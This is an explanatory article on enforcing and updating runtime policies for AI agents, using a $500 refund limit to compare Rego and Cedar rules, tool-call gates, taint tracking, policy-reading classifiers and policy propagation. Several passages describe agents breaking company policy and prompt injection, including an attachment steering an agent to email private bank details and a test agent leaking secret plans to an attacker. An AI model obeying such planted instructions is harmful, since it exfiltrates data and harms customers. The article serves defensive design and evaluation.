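Microsoft's specification works with Rego, the language of a general-purpose policy engine named Open Policy Agent (OPA). In the format of Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, a configuration file connects the policy to the hook before each tool call. The core of the policy would be:

```
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "over_refund_limit"} if {
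  input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"
  input.tool.name == "refund"
  input.policy_target.value.amount > 500
}
```

The verdict is "deny" only if all three lines in the last block are true. They are all true for a $700 refund, so the developer's program doesn't run the function. For a $400 refund, the last line is false, so the default verdict, "allow", applies.

This is the opposite of Cedar's default, and the difference matters when the code changes but the rule doesn't. Suppose a developer renames the function's input from `amount` to `refund_amount` without telling the finance team. A Rego rule that tests a missing value doesn't apply and raises no error, so the $700 refund goes through. Microsoft's software fails closed if the configuration file points to missing data, but here the file is correct and only the rule is out of date. With the Cedar permit, the same renaming would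 block all refunds until someone fixed the rule.

One line in the Rego policy sets the default, so the company could change it to "deny" and write a rule that allows refunds up to $500. It would then need a rule for every other tool that passes through the hook.

In Rego, adding a second rule lowers the limit if both rules deny requests. If one rule denies refunds above $1,000 and a new one denies refunds above $500, a $700 refund matches the new rule and is denied. But Rego has no built-in priority like Cedar's. In Microsoft's tutorial, one rule denies emails to outside addresses and another removes tracking tokens from the text before the email is sent. An outside email with a token matches both, so the rules give two different values for one verdict. OPA treats that as an error, which should lead Microsoft's software to deny the email, though with a less helpful reason.

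### Checking the facts before a tool runs

Software can check the refund limit just by comparing the amount in the call with the limit. Many business rules are just as mechanical but depend on facts stored elsewhere, such as whether a customer's ticket is refundable. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured the effect of having software check such facts before the agent acts.

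In the airline part of the τ²-bench benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers and must follow a written company policy. The tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. For example, the agent might cancel a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to cancel, and the conversation would look like a success.

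The researchers then put four checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools. The first blocks cancellations ruled out by the fare, timing, insurance or flight status. The second checks changes to baggage, the third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks changes to records the agent hasn't read. Each gate is a short piece of code that compares the proposed call with the database. If it rejects the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

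With the gates, the agent's success rate across all 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, based on five runs of each task with the gates and five without. In a repetition with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

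Blocking an agent can help it succeed, because a wrongful cancellation ruins the task for good, while a rejected one leaves the agent free to find a permitted solution. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. With the gates, the agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, against at most 1 in 16 without them, because the gate checked the database instead of relying on the customer's claims. In another task, the agent was repeatedly blocked by the gate and failed all five times.

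All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Reddy and colleagues credit nearly the whole gain to the cancellation gate. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, since removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only two points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by three to six points, so a company that adds rules without checking them could easily make its agent worse.

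They also wrote the gates using the same policy and tasks they used for the test, and they didn't try repeating the rules in the prompt instead. Gates didn't help in the benchmark's retail part, where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. Likewise, if the refund company's payment system already rejected anything above $500, a hook with the same limit would add little.

The study supports checking tool calls against stored facts. However, the gates ran inside the test program, not on a remote service, so the study provides no evidence about changing the rules remotely.

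### Rules that need the history

Limiting a customer's total refunds in one session requires a record of earlier refunds, which AWS's gateway can keep. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses rules that need more than a running total.

Suppose the refund agent opens a customer's attachment, then opens an internal list of other customers' bank details, and then emails an outside address. The agent may have a good reason for any one of these steps, but together they suggest that the attachment contained hidden instructions to steal the list. A rule that checks only the email call can't distinguish this email from an ordinary one.

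Palumbo and colleagues describe Cedar and OPA as built for stateless or "weakly-stateful" decisions, which depend on who is asking and what they want to use. A developer could pass the session's history to Rego, as Microsoft's format allows, but would have to work out which earlier events influenced the email. Their own system, FORGE, does this automatically. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each to the events it may depend on. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts:

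```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the second line refers to itself, it follows the attachment's influence through any number of steps. The last line denies an action that sends something outside if the action is tainted and carries secret data. `HasSecret` has two lines of its own that follow secret data in the same way. As in Cedar, a "deny" overrides an "allow", but whoever runs FORGE chooses the default.

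In a small test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials, despite instructions not to leak data. With FORGE, it leaked nothing and still sent the harmless emails.

The researchers also ran FORGE on τ²-bench with three stronger models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail, where Reddy and colleagues also found little to gain. GPT-5.2's success in the airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. Reddy and colleagues had measured a rise from 61.2% to 71.6% with their gates for the same model, but treated it as only suggestive because they hadn't repeated the experiment. FORGE's result makes their finding more believable, even though its rules were different. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse with FORGE in the airline tasks, so the benefit depends on the model.

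The drawback of tracking influence is that FORGE can't detect which messages a model used, so it treats each response as depending on everything earlier in the conversation. One untrusted document can therefore taint everything that follows. This drawback shows up on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in what an agent's tools return. All the agents in this table run on GPT-4o and had their user's request repeated to them after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defense.

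| Additional defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the allowed tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules about where each action and its inputs came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, stricter rules on the flow of information | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE stopped the most attacks, but the much simpler tool filter also stopped most of them and left the agent considerably more useful. A company whose agent handles medical records might accept losing a quarter of its completed tasks for the extra protection, but one that mainly worries about $700 refunds probably would not.

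### The same command, allowed and then denied

The refund agent's order-analysis tool, which runs programs that the model writes, is a harder case, since a hook on the tool receives only the program's text. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with agents that run arbitrary commands. In their example, a company lets an agent upload a status report to an outside website but wants to keep its inventory file private. The agent does three things:

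1. It uploads the report.
2. It copies the inventory into the report.
3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as in step 1.

A rule that checks only the command must treat steps 1 and 3 alike, so it either blocks a harmless upload or leaks the inventory. Tether instead keeps a label on each file. The report starts out public, and the copy in step 2 makes it sensitive. The rule permits uploads of public files only, so it allows step 1 and denies step 3. Copying the inventory through several temporary files first makes no difference, because each copy gets the same label. Sistla and colleagues criticize AWS's history-based rules because, without labels on files, a rule has to reconstruct the path of the data over a fixed number of steps.

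To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. If the rules permit everything the command has done, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. The refund company would then judge a program by the payment it tries to make rather than by its text.

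If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if it didn't. This assumption caused false alarms in 2.3% of harmless runs on one coding benchmark and 5.0% on another. Tether blocked all of the in-scope attacks. The scope excludes attacks that go through databases or background programs, which Tether can't trace in detail, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, such as one that gets an agent to promise a customer $700.

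### Rules that a model decides

To stop that promise, the company needs a rule such as "the agent must not promise a refund that nobody has approved". It can't write this rule as a comparison because a promise can be worded in too many ways, so the evaluator has to be a model that reads the message.

Until recently, defining a rule outside the agent's code usually meant training a classifier. People label thousands of messages as acceptable or not, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier does not receive the policy itself, so changing the policy means labeling new examples and training again. A change could therefore take weeks even if the company kept the rule on a central service.

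The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released on October 29, 2025, avoid this by taking the policy as an input. For each judgment, the model receives the written policy and the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a conclusion. To change the rule, someone edits the text. OpenAI developed the approach for its own products, where it uses small, fast classifiers to select which content to examine more closely. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

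OpenAI admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model reached 46.3% accuracy and the smaller one 43.6% on a test with several policies at once. An answer counted only if the model was right about every policy, so these figures understate its accuracy on individual policies. On an older set of moderation examples, both models reached an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

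### How well do these models follow an unfamiliar policy?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more detail, with 1,000 conversations and three written policies for each. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expresses everything through invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. The model must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

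| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The refund company could give a model one rule at a time, since the open model did far better that way, especially when there were exceptions. This takes more computing, because a policy of 30 rules needs 30 answers. Zhang and colleagues had also grouped related parts of the policy in advance.

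A common mistake was to react to certain words without checking who said them or whether the speaker negated them. For example, a model might read "I can't promise you a refund" as a promise.

Accuracy can be much higher for one carefully written policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports 96.8% accuracy at spotting sensitive data in 927 prompts to coding agents. The same model reached only 64.6% with a one-line instruction instead of the full policy, so accuracy depends heavily on the policy text. The median response took 669 milliseconds, compared with 36 milliseconds for a one-rule check in Agent Control's own laptop benchmark.

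A company that wants to change rules remotely needs the model's verdict to change when the text does. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting just that rule from the policy and asking the model again. The correct answer was now "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. If the refund company used DynaGuard as its evaluator and dropped a rule, the agent might go on obeying that rule most of the time.

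Models have a similar problem with new prohibitions. *SingGuard* (2026) tested models on content they normally consider harmless but the supplied policy forbids. Accuracy ranged from 38% for a general-purpose model to 57% for the best version of SingGuard, a model designed for changing policies. If the finance team suddenly banned offers of store credit, such a model might miss about half of them.

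Newer models do better on some tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces a model that identified exactly the right rules in 70.7% of cases on DynaBench, another benchmark of written policies. However, Zhang and colleagues note that many of DynaBench's rules are simple instructions such as "Never use emojis." On a different dataset, AdaGuard was still 88.4% accurate at judging whether a conversation broke a policy of 51 to 100 rules.

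A company can also use the model for only part of the decision. In Microsoft's format, a Rego rule can use a classifier's answer as one of its facts. The classifier would only decide whether a message promises a refund, and ordinary logic would check whether the amount is above $500 and whether anyone has approved it. The finance team could then change the limit without changing the text that the classifier reads. The rule would still miss any promise that the classifier fails to recognize.

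## How does a changed policy reach agents that are already running?

Suppose the refund company's finance team lowers the limit from $1,000 to $500 at 2:00 p.m. The policy service now has the new limit, but the company's 200 agent processes have been running since morning. One of them could still pay out $700 ten seconds later, depending on which copy of the policy the decision point reads and how old that copy is.

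A changed policy can reach running agents in three common ways. A server can decide every call, each agent process can fetch a new policy snapshot at regular intervals (polling), or the server can send each change to the processes as it happens (push).

### When a server decides every call

With a deciding server, the agents hold no rules at all. The edit reaches the next refund like this:

1. At 2:00:00, the finance team saves the $500 limit and the server stores it.
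2. At 2:00:10, an agent is about to refund $700. Its hook sends the amount to the server and waits.
3. The server reads the current rule, compares 700 with 500 and returns "deny".

The agents have nothing to update, so the change applies to all 200 processes at once. AWS's gateway has the same advantage because it applies the rules itself and the agents keep no copy. A very large service may run several decision servers that each keep their own copy, which brings back a short delay.

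In exchange, every call with a hook must wait for an answer over the network, which won't come if the server is down. According to Agent Control's introductory page, deny rules fail closed on error by default, so refunds would stop during an outage. The project's Python client waits up to 30 seconds for the server by default, and if the hook uses the same setting, a customer could wait that long before the agent gives up.

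### When agents poll for a snapshot

With polling, each process checks refunds against its own policy snapshot and asks the server for a new one after every refresh interval. Take a process that refreshes every 60 seconds and last did so at 1:59:40:

1. At 2:00:00, the finance team saves the $500 limit. The process still has $1,000.
2. At 2:00:10, the process compares $700 with $1,000 and allows the refund.
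3. At 2:00:40, it fetches a new snapshot.
4. From then on, it denies refunds above $500.

The processes started at different times, so their refreshes are probably spread over the minute. After 30 seconds, about half of them still have the old limit. A customer whose $700 request fails could open a new chat, reach a different process and get the money.

If N processes each make r refund calls a minute and the refresh interval is T minutes, the number of calls they check against the old limit is about:

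old-limit calls ≈ N × r × T / 2

For this company, that is 200 × 2 × 1 / 2 = 200 calls, though most of them will be for amounts that both limits allow. A five-second interval would cut the number to about 17. It would also raise snapshot requests from about 3 a second to 40, which isn't much for a server.

Polling for policy is much older than AI agents. Oracle's documentation for a "policy agent" that controlled access to websites gives a default polling interval of three minutes. Each site decides how much delay it can accept, and the documentation recommends setting the interval to that delay or to the time after which an idle user's session expires, whichever is shorter. The refund company could choose its interval the same way, based on how long it can tolerate the old limit.

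An outage does less immediate harm under polling, because the process can keep checking refunds without the server. When a refresh fails, Agent Control's package keeps the previous snapshot. The documentation calls this "fail-open behavior", but the agent still denies a $1,400 refund under the old $1,000 limit. The greater danger is that nobody notices the policy is out of date. The documentation gives no age at which an old snapshot expires, so a process that can reach the payment system but not the policy server could apply the $1,000 limit all day. A process that starts during the outage has no previous snapshot to use.

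Developers can also turn off background refresh by setting the refresh interval to 0. An agent that decides from its snapshot would then keep the rules it loaded at the start until the company restarted it, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the policy outside the code.

### When the server pushes changes

With push, the server notifies each process as soon as someone saves an edit. The $500 limit could reach all 200 processes in well under a second, and each refund check would still run locally. But the server has to track which processes are running and be able to reach them, and a process that misses the message won't detect that it missed anything.

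For this reason, a sensible push design also polls. Ping Identity's *Web Agents* describes this combination for software that guards websites. A web agent with central configuration uses its cached settings until the server announces a change or a reload interval runs out, whichever comes first. If the announcement gets lost, the web agent is out of date only until the next reload. However, the notifications apply only to settings that the software can swap while it runs.

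| | Server decides | Polling | Push with polling as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the $500 limit applies | Next call | Up to one refresh interval later | Usually at once, otherwise at the next poll |
| Added time per refund | A network round trip plus the test | The test | The test |
| If the server is unreachable | No verdict | The old limit stays | The old limit stays |
| Can processes disagree? | No, if the server has one copy | Yes, for up to one interval | Briefly |

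Polling reduces traffic only if processes poll less often than they make calls that need a decision. Each of the company's 200 processes makes two refund calls a minute, so a server that decided every refund would receive 400 requests a minute. Polling every 60 seconds would halve that to 200, and polling every 30 seconds would save nothing. The savings are larger for an agent that checks dozens of model and tool calls a minute.

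### Does the next request really use the new rule?

Sheth says the next request uses the new rule, while the documentation for version 6.5.0 of Agent Control's Python package gives a 60-second default. These don't necessarily conflict, because they may describe different evaluations.

If the refund rule's `execution` field is set to the server, the server can use the $500 limit on the next call, as Sheth says. If the rule runs on the client, the agent's process relies on its snapshot, which can be up to 60 seconds out of date. Sheth allows for this earlier in the post, where he writes that the decorator calls the server "or local cache, when configured".

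The documentation doesn't cover whether the snapshot also affects rules that run on the server. It might, because a package could save time by checking its snapshot first and contacting the server only if the snapshot lists a server rule for that step. Then a change from $1,000 to $500 in an existing rule would apply at once, but a function's first rule would not apply until the snapshot was refreshed. Strands Agents describes agents that "fetch their assigned controls at runtime" and then evaluate them on each step, which is consistent with either design.

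Version 6.5.0 is also old by now. PyPI's *recent updates for agent-control-sdk* (2026), a release feed from the main public index of Python packages, dates it to March 6, five days before the launch post. Sixteen newer versions had come out by April 14. Splunk's documentation, which covers even later versions, gives some support to Sheth's claim. According to Splunk's *Create a control*, a rule attached to a running agent "takes effect immediately". But the interface still offers `Client` as a place to run a rule, and a client has to obtain the rule before it can run it. The sample code in Splunk's *Initialize and configure Agent Control* doesn't set a refresh interval, so an agent built from it uses the default in its installed version.

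A company can test whether and when a changed rule reaches its running agents in a few minutes. It could add a rule that logs refunds and does nothing else, note the time, and see when the first log entry arrives from each process. It should test both a server rule and a client rule, and repeat the tests after upgrading the package.

In Splunk's version, the change could take much longer than 60 seconds to reach an agent, because attaching a rule creates a copy that later edits to the original don't update. If the finance team lowers the limit in the main list of controls, the refund agent keeps its $1,000 limit until somebody edits its copy too. Sheth's promise that a compliance team can update a policy "across every agent with a single change" therefore doesn't hold for rules that Splunk's customers have already attached. The open-source project's setup script attaches a rule by its ID,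 which suggests that several agents can share one copy. If so, a single edit would be enough.

### How many milliseconds does a check add?

Agent Control's developers measured their server on an Apple M5 laptop with 16 GB of memory. They ran each scenario for two minutes, with five simultaneous users to measure response times and 10 to 20 to measure how many requests the server could handle. Their results were:

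| Request | Median time | 99% finished within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate 1 rule | 36 ms | 61 ms | 437 |
| Evaluate 10 rules | 35 ms | 66 ms | 349 |
| Evaluate 50 rules | 63 ms | 91 ms | 199 |
| Fetch a snapshot of 5 to 50 rules | 20–27 ms | 27–61 ms | 273–392 |

The rules all checked 500 characters of text. Going from 1 rule to 10 made no real difference to the median, and 50 rules added only 27 milliseconds, so most of the time for a single rule seems to go into handling the request rather than running the test. Fetching a snapshot takes nearly as long as evaluating one rule, but a background process does it once a minute, so no customer waits for it.

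Twenty checks in a refund conversation would add about 0.7 seconds in total, which is probably tolerable for an agent that already takes seconds for each model response. The company's 400 refund calls a minute come to about 7 a second, far below what the laptop could handle.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a policy engine that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that 99% of these checks finish in under 0.1 milliseconds. On these figures, the engine would be more than 600 times as fast as Agent Control, whose figure is 61 milliseconds.

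But the two figures measure different things. Agent Control's figure covers a complete request to a server that runs alongside a database. Microsoft's covers an engine that keeps no record between calls and that the agent's own program can load, so a check needs no network request. Agent Control's client-side rules would be a fairer comparison, but its benchmark table doesn't include them. Help Net Security also doesn't describe Microsoft's test conditions, such as the computer, the rules or the number of simultaneous users.

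The engine has also changed. In version 5.0 of the toolkit, Microsoft made its Agent Control Specification the policy layer. *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes a core written in Rust, a fast compiled language, which the toolkit calls through a Python package. The 0.1-millisecond figure may describe the old engine.

Neither figure is a good guide to production. Agent Control's developers call their numbers "directional" and warn against using them to plan capacity. In their test the server ran on a laptop, while a real agent might call a server in another building or another country. The 0.1 milliseconds is only the time to apply a policy that is already in the agent's process. If a new limit takes a minute to get there, the process keeps applying the old one for that minute.

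How a policy is delivered hardly affects the speed of rules that need a model to read the text, because running the model takes far longer than the request to the server.

### Plans formed under the old policy

Even if every process gets the new limit at once, some agents will be in the middle of a task. An agent may have told a customer at 1:59 that a $700 refund was fine. When it calls `refund` at 2:01, the hook denies the call. The denial is right for the company, but the model's earlier promise is still in the conversation, and the model has to handle the request another way.

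Raising a limit can go wrong too. If the finance team raises the refund limit from $500 to $1,000, an agent that has just refused a $700 refund may never try again, and a hook can only allow calls that the agent makes.

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a permission changes while a team of agents is working. The teams had two, four or eight agents that passed information to one another. In each trial, the researchers reversed the policy, so that a forbidden action became allowed, or the reverse. They compared three ways of handling the change, with 240 trials for each. In 120 of each method's 240 trials, the current policy allowed the action and the agents were supposed to carry it out.

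| How the agents handled the change | Forbidden actions carried out | Permitted actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Kept using the old policy | 120 of 240 trials | 0 of 120 |
| Read the current policy again before proposing an action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, and software also checked the version | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The new policy completely reversed the old one, so the agents with the old policy got every trial wrong. They did what the new policy forbade and failed to do what it allowed. Rereading the current policy fixed all but one trial.

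The version check stopped that last forbidden action too, but it also blocked 37 of the 120 permitted ones. At the refund company, this would be like refusing almost a third of valid refunds to stop one bad one. A bank might accept that for large transfers, at least if a person could quickly approve the refused ones, but it wouldn't be worth it for $700 refunds.

The actions were probably lost more because of how the researchers built this check than because of version checks in general. The software accepted a proposal only if it could match it to the right action and to a correct record of where the information behind it came from, which it did for only 170 of the 240 proposals. Elsewhere in the paper, such records were complete in 69% of cases when models wrote them and in all cases when ordinary software did. In one example, a model correctly stated that an action was allowed but added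 a stray period to the record's identifier, so the software rejected the action.

So developers shouldn't ask a model to copy a version number from one message to the next, since the hook's code can attach it. Newer models might make fewer copying mistakes than the ones in this paper, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, which date from 2025 or earlier.

A second experiment in the paper tested whether an agent could repair a plan made under the old policy. Each method again had 240 trials, and the current policy allowed the action in half of them. The software rejected all of the agents' outdated proposals, which prevented every forbidden action but also blocked the 120 permitted ones. The researchers then told the agents what didn't match and gave them one chance to correct the proposal, but none of the corrected proposals passed. When the agents instead started from the current policy,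 they carried out all 120 permitted actions.

This is a fairly strong argument for starting over. If the limit changes during a conversation, the refund agent's program could give the model the new limit and have it plan again, instead of returning an error and relying on the model to repair the old plan. But the experiment gave the agents only one attempt at a repair, and more attempts might have worked.

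### Approvals that outlive their reasons

A person's approval can also go out of date, and there is more time for this to happen because people may take hours to answer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may transfer at most 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Transfers A and B would each spend 1 more, so only one of them fits within the limit.

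1. A's agent asks to transfer 1 credit. The total would be 10, which is within the limit, but the transfer needs a manager's approval, so it waits.
2. While the manager is deciding, B's agent transfers 1 credit. This is also within the limit, and the total is now 10.
3. The manager approves A.
4. If the system treats the approval as final, it carries out A and the total reaches 11.

Each decision was correct when it was made. The manager approved A because the team had 1 credit left, but by step 4 it had none. If the system checks the rule again before step 4, it finds that the 10 credits already used plus 1 for A would exceed the limit of 10, and it denies A.

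In this example, the rule stays the same while a fact it reads, the amount spent, changes. An edited rule can cause the same problem. If the refund company sends a $700 refund to a supervisor at 1:55 under the $1,000 limit, and the supervisor approves it at 2:05, the approval relies on a limit that no longer applies. In Peng and Wu's design, the limit is also a fact that the rule looks up, so a second check would use the new limit.

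The same gap can occur within a fraction of a second when two agents act at once. Both check the budget at 9 credits, get "allow", and spend. Peng and Wu tested this with 256 simultaneous transfers and a budget that covered only 50. In one version, a program supplied the amount spent so far with each request to Cedar, the language behind AWS's rules. This version let through about 81 transfers on average. Cedar applied the rule correctly to the number it received, but that number was out of date by the time the transfer took place. Their own prototype, MasuGate, locks the team's budget from the check until the transfer is complete, and let through exactly 50.

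A system can't keep everything locked while it waits for a manager's approval, so Peng and Wu compared several ways of waiting. In their test, one transfer needed an approval that took a second, 16 unrelated transfers drew on other budgets, and one competing transfer drew on the same budget as the first.

| While the approval is pending | The rival transfer | The approved transfer | The 16 unrelated transfers |
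|---|---|---|---|
| Lock every budget | Can't get in first | Goes through | Wait for the approval |
| Lock nothing, check again afterward | Goes through | Denied | Go through |
| Lock only this team's budget | Waits about a second, then denied | Goes through | Go through |
| Reserve the amount | Denied at once | Goes through | Go through |

Checking again keeps the team within its budget but wastes the manager's time, because the rival can always act first. In a larger test with many teams, every approval became invalid this way. Reserving the amount avoids this without making the rival wait, but fewer unrelated transfers finish in time when the system is busy. With 64 teams, only 12% of them finished within the one-second wait, compared with 18% when the system checked again. Peng and Wu blame the prototype's overhead.

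A reservation protects an approval from other spending, but the company still has to decide what happens if the finance team lowers the limit in the meantime. It could honor refunds a supervisor had already approved, which is fairer to customers, or check them against the new limit. If the limit was lowered in response to fraud, the company should almost certainly check them again.

Peng and Wu also compared MasuGate with two existing products on a scripted purchasing task that used no language model. With version 4.1.0 of Microsoft's toolkit, an average of 72 purchases went through, but about 13 of them were no longer justified when they did. The toolkit's own cost limiter made no errors, because it checks and charges its budget in one step. The errors came from team budgets and stock levels, which were kept in another database. MasuGate completed about 71 purchases, all of them valid. Peng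 and Wu designed both MasuGate and the test. They set up the shared budgets and stock to make agents collide often, so real workloads would probably produce fewer errors.

### Versions attached to an approval

The earlier suggestion that the payment system should demand proof of an "allow" verdict can solve much of this, provided that the proof records what the verdict was based on. For a $700 refund, it might contain:

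```
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order": "A-2041",
  "order_revision": 3,
  "amount": 700,
  "policy_version": 41,
  "verdict": "allow"
}
```

When the finance team saves the $500 limit, the policy version becomes 42. A refund that has been waiting in a queue since 1:55 is still marked version 41, so the payment system sends it back for a new decision, which is "deny".

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a version number of this kind, called an authority epoch. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, and the epoch moves to 42. The program that submits orders to the market must reject the queued order and get a completely new authorization before any retry.

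In that example, market conditions changed, and the unedited policy gave the agent less authority under the new conditions. A version number that counted only edits would have missed this. But the epoch stays the same if a change makes no difference to what the agent may do. If the finance team corrected a spelling mistake in an error message, no waiting refunds would have to go back.

Lowering the limit would still send back some refunds unnecessarily. A $300 refund is allowed under both limits, but it also carries the number 41. This does little harm if software resubmits the refund automatically, because the new check allows it. If the company leaves resubmission to the model, it may lose valid refunds, as happened with Zhang and Lyu's version check.

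The policy version isn't enough by itself, so the proof above also records a revision number for the order. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, found a system for approving coding agents' actions that lacked such a number. One session asked for permission to write to a file. Before it wrote, a second session got its own approval and changed the file. The first session's approval was still valid, and the software confirmed the user, the file, the operation and the permission version. It didn't check whether the file's contents were still those the approval referred to, so the first session overwrote the second session's changes.

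This happened in one live run. In a separate controlled test, software that tied each approval to the file's revision blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites. The equivalent at the refund company would be another agent refunding an order while the first refund waited for a supervisor. The customer would get the money twice, even if the limit and the policy version hadn't changed.

There is less evidence for authority epochs. Shajari tested the design only with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, and claims only that it works in that setting.

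The payment system also has to compare the versions and send the money in a single step. Otherwise the limit could change between the two. A database can usually guarantee this for records it holds, but the refund company probably pays through an outside provider, which doesn't track policy versions. For this case, Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget first, giving the payment a unique identifier so that a retry can't pay twice, and using up or releasing the reservation once the provider reports the result. MasuGate doesn't do this yet.

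## What does redeployment cost, and how much does a remote update save?

If the refund company kept its $1,000 limit in the agent's code, lowering it to $500 would mean editing one number and redeploying the agent. The edit would take a minute. Most of the work would be getting the new version through review, tests and a release queue, and then into 200 running processes.

### From one edited number to 200 new processes

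Suppose the finance team decides on the new limit at 9:00 a.m. The times below are invented, but a company could easily take this long.

| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | A developer picks up the request and edits the limit | 20 |
| Review | A colleague reads the change, mostly after a wait | 120 |
| Tests | Software runs the agent's tests, including some trial conversations | 45 |
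| Build | Software packages the new version | 15 |
| Release | The new version waits for approval or for the next release slot | 40 |
| Replacement | New processes take over from old ones, ten at a time | 60 |

The first new process starts at 1:00 p.m. and the last at 2:00 p.m.

Customers may notice the replacement step, because each old process has conversations in progress. If the company stops the process at once, customers lose those conversations unless the agent has saved them elsewhere. The company can instead drain the process, sending it no new conversations and letting it finish the ones it has, but then the old $1,000 limit applies for as long as a customer keeps a chat open. A remote update avoids this choice because the conversation continues and its later refund calls get the new limit.

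A release also includes whatever else developers have changed since the last one. If a colleague's edit to the search tool breaks the agent, the company will probably go back to the previous version, which also restores the old $1,000 limit. Editing a rule on a policy service doesn't release other people's code changes.

### How long do real teams take?

DORA, a Google research program, surveys companies about how they deliver software. Its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, is based on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. The report defines lead time as the time between a developer committing a change to the shared code and that change running in production. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a return to the old version.

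Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?* summarizes the answers. Only 9.4% of teams had a lead time under an hour, while 31.9% took between a day and a week and 43.5% took more than a week. The refund company's five hours would be shorter than the lead time of about three quarters of teams. Deployments also failed often, with 39.5% of teams reporting failure rates above 16% and only 8.5% reporting rates of 2% or less.

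These figures cover all kinds of software and are rough, because respondents estimated their own teams' performance. Lead time also excludes any days a request waits before a developer starts on it. But a team that takes a week over a routine change may release an urgent one in an afternoon, so the survey probably overstates the delay in an emergency.

CircleCI (2026), which sells automated building and testing, found that only 70.8% of its customers' runs succeeded on the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which teams usually release. The typical team took 72 minutes to repair a failure. If somebody else's change has broken the main branch, the new refund limit may have to wait for the repair.

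### How many refunds get the old limit?

The earlier formula for polling, N × r × T / 2, started from the moment the finance team saved the new limit. A redeployment adds a long wait before any process changes. If L is the number of minutes from the decision until the first process has the new limit, and T is now the number of minutes over which the rest follow at an even pace, the formula becomes:

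old-limit calls = N × r × (L + T/2)

All the calls in the first L minutes get the old limit, as do about half of those in the next T minutes.

For the redeployment above, L is 240 and T is 60. For a remote update, suppose somebody needs five minutes to edit and save the rule, and the processes fetch it over the following minute:

- Redeployment: 200 × 2 × (240 + 30) = 108,000 calls
- Remote update: 200 × 2 × (5 + 0.5) = 2,200 calls

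Most of these calls would get the same answer under either limit. If one in a hundred is for more than $500 but no more than $1,000, about 1,080 refunds that the finance team wanted to stop would go through with a redeployment, compared with 22 with a remote update.

The remote update looks 49 times better only because nobody has tested the new policy. Two hours of testing would raise L to 360 for the redeployment and 125 for the remote update. The table also includes a faster team, whose redeployment takes 45 minutes to reach the first process and ten more minutes to reach the rest.

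| Method | Old-limit calls, no policy testing | Old-limit calls, two hours of policy testing |
|---|---|---|
| Redeployment in five hours | 108,000 | 156,000 |
| Redeployment in 55 minutes | 20,000 | 68,000 |
| Remote update | 2,200 | 50,200 |

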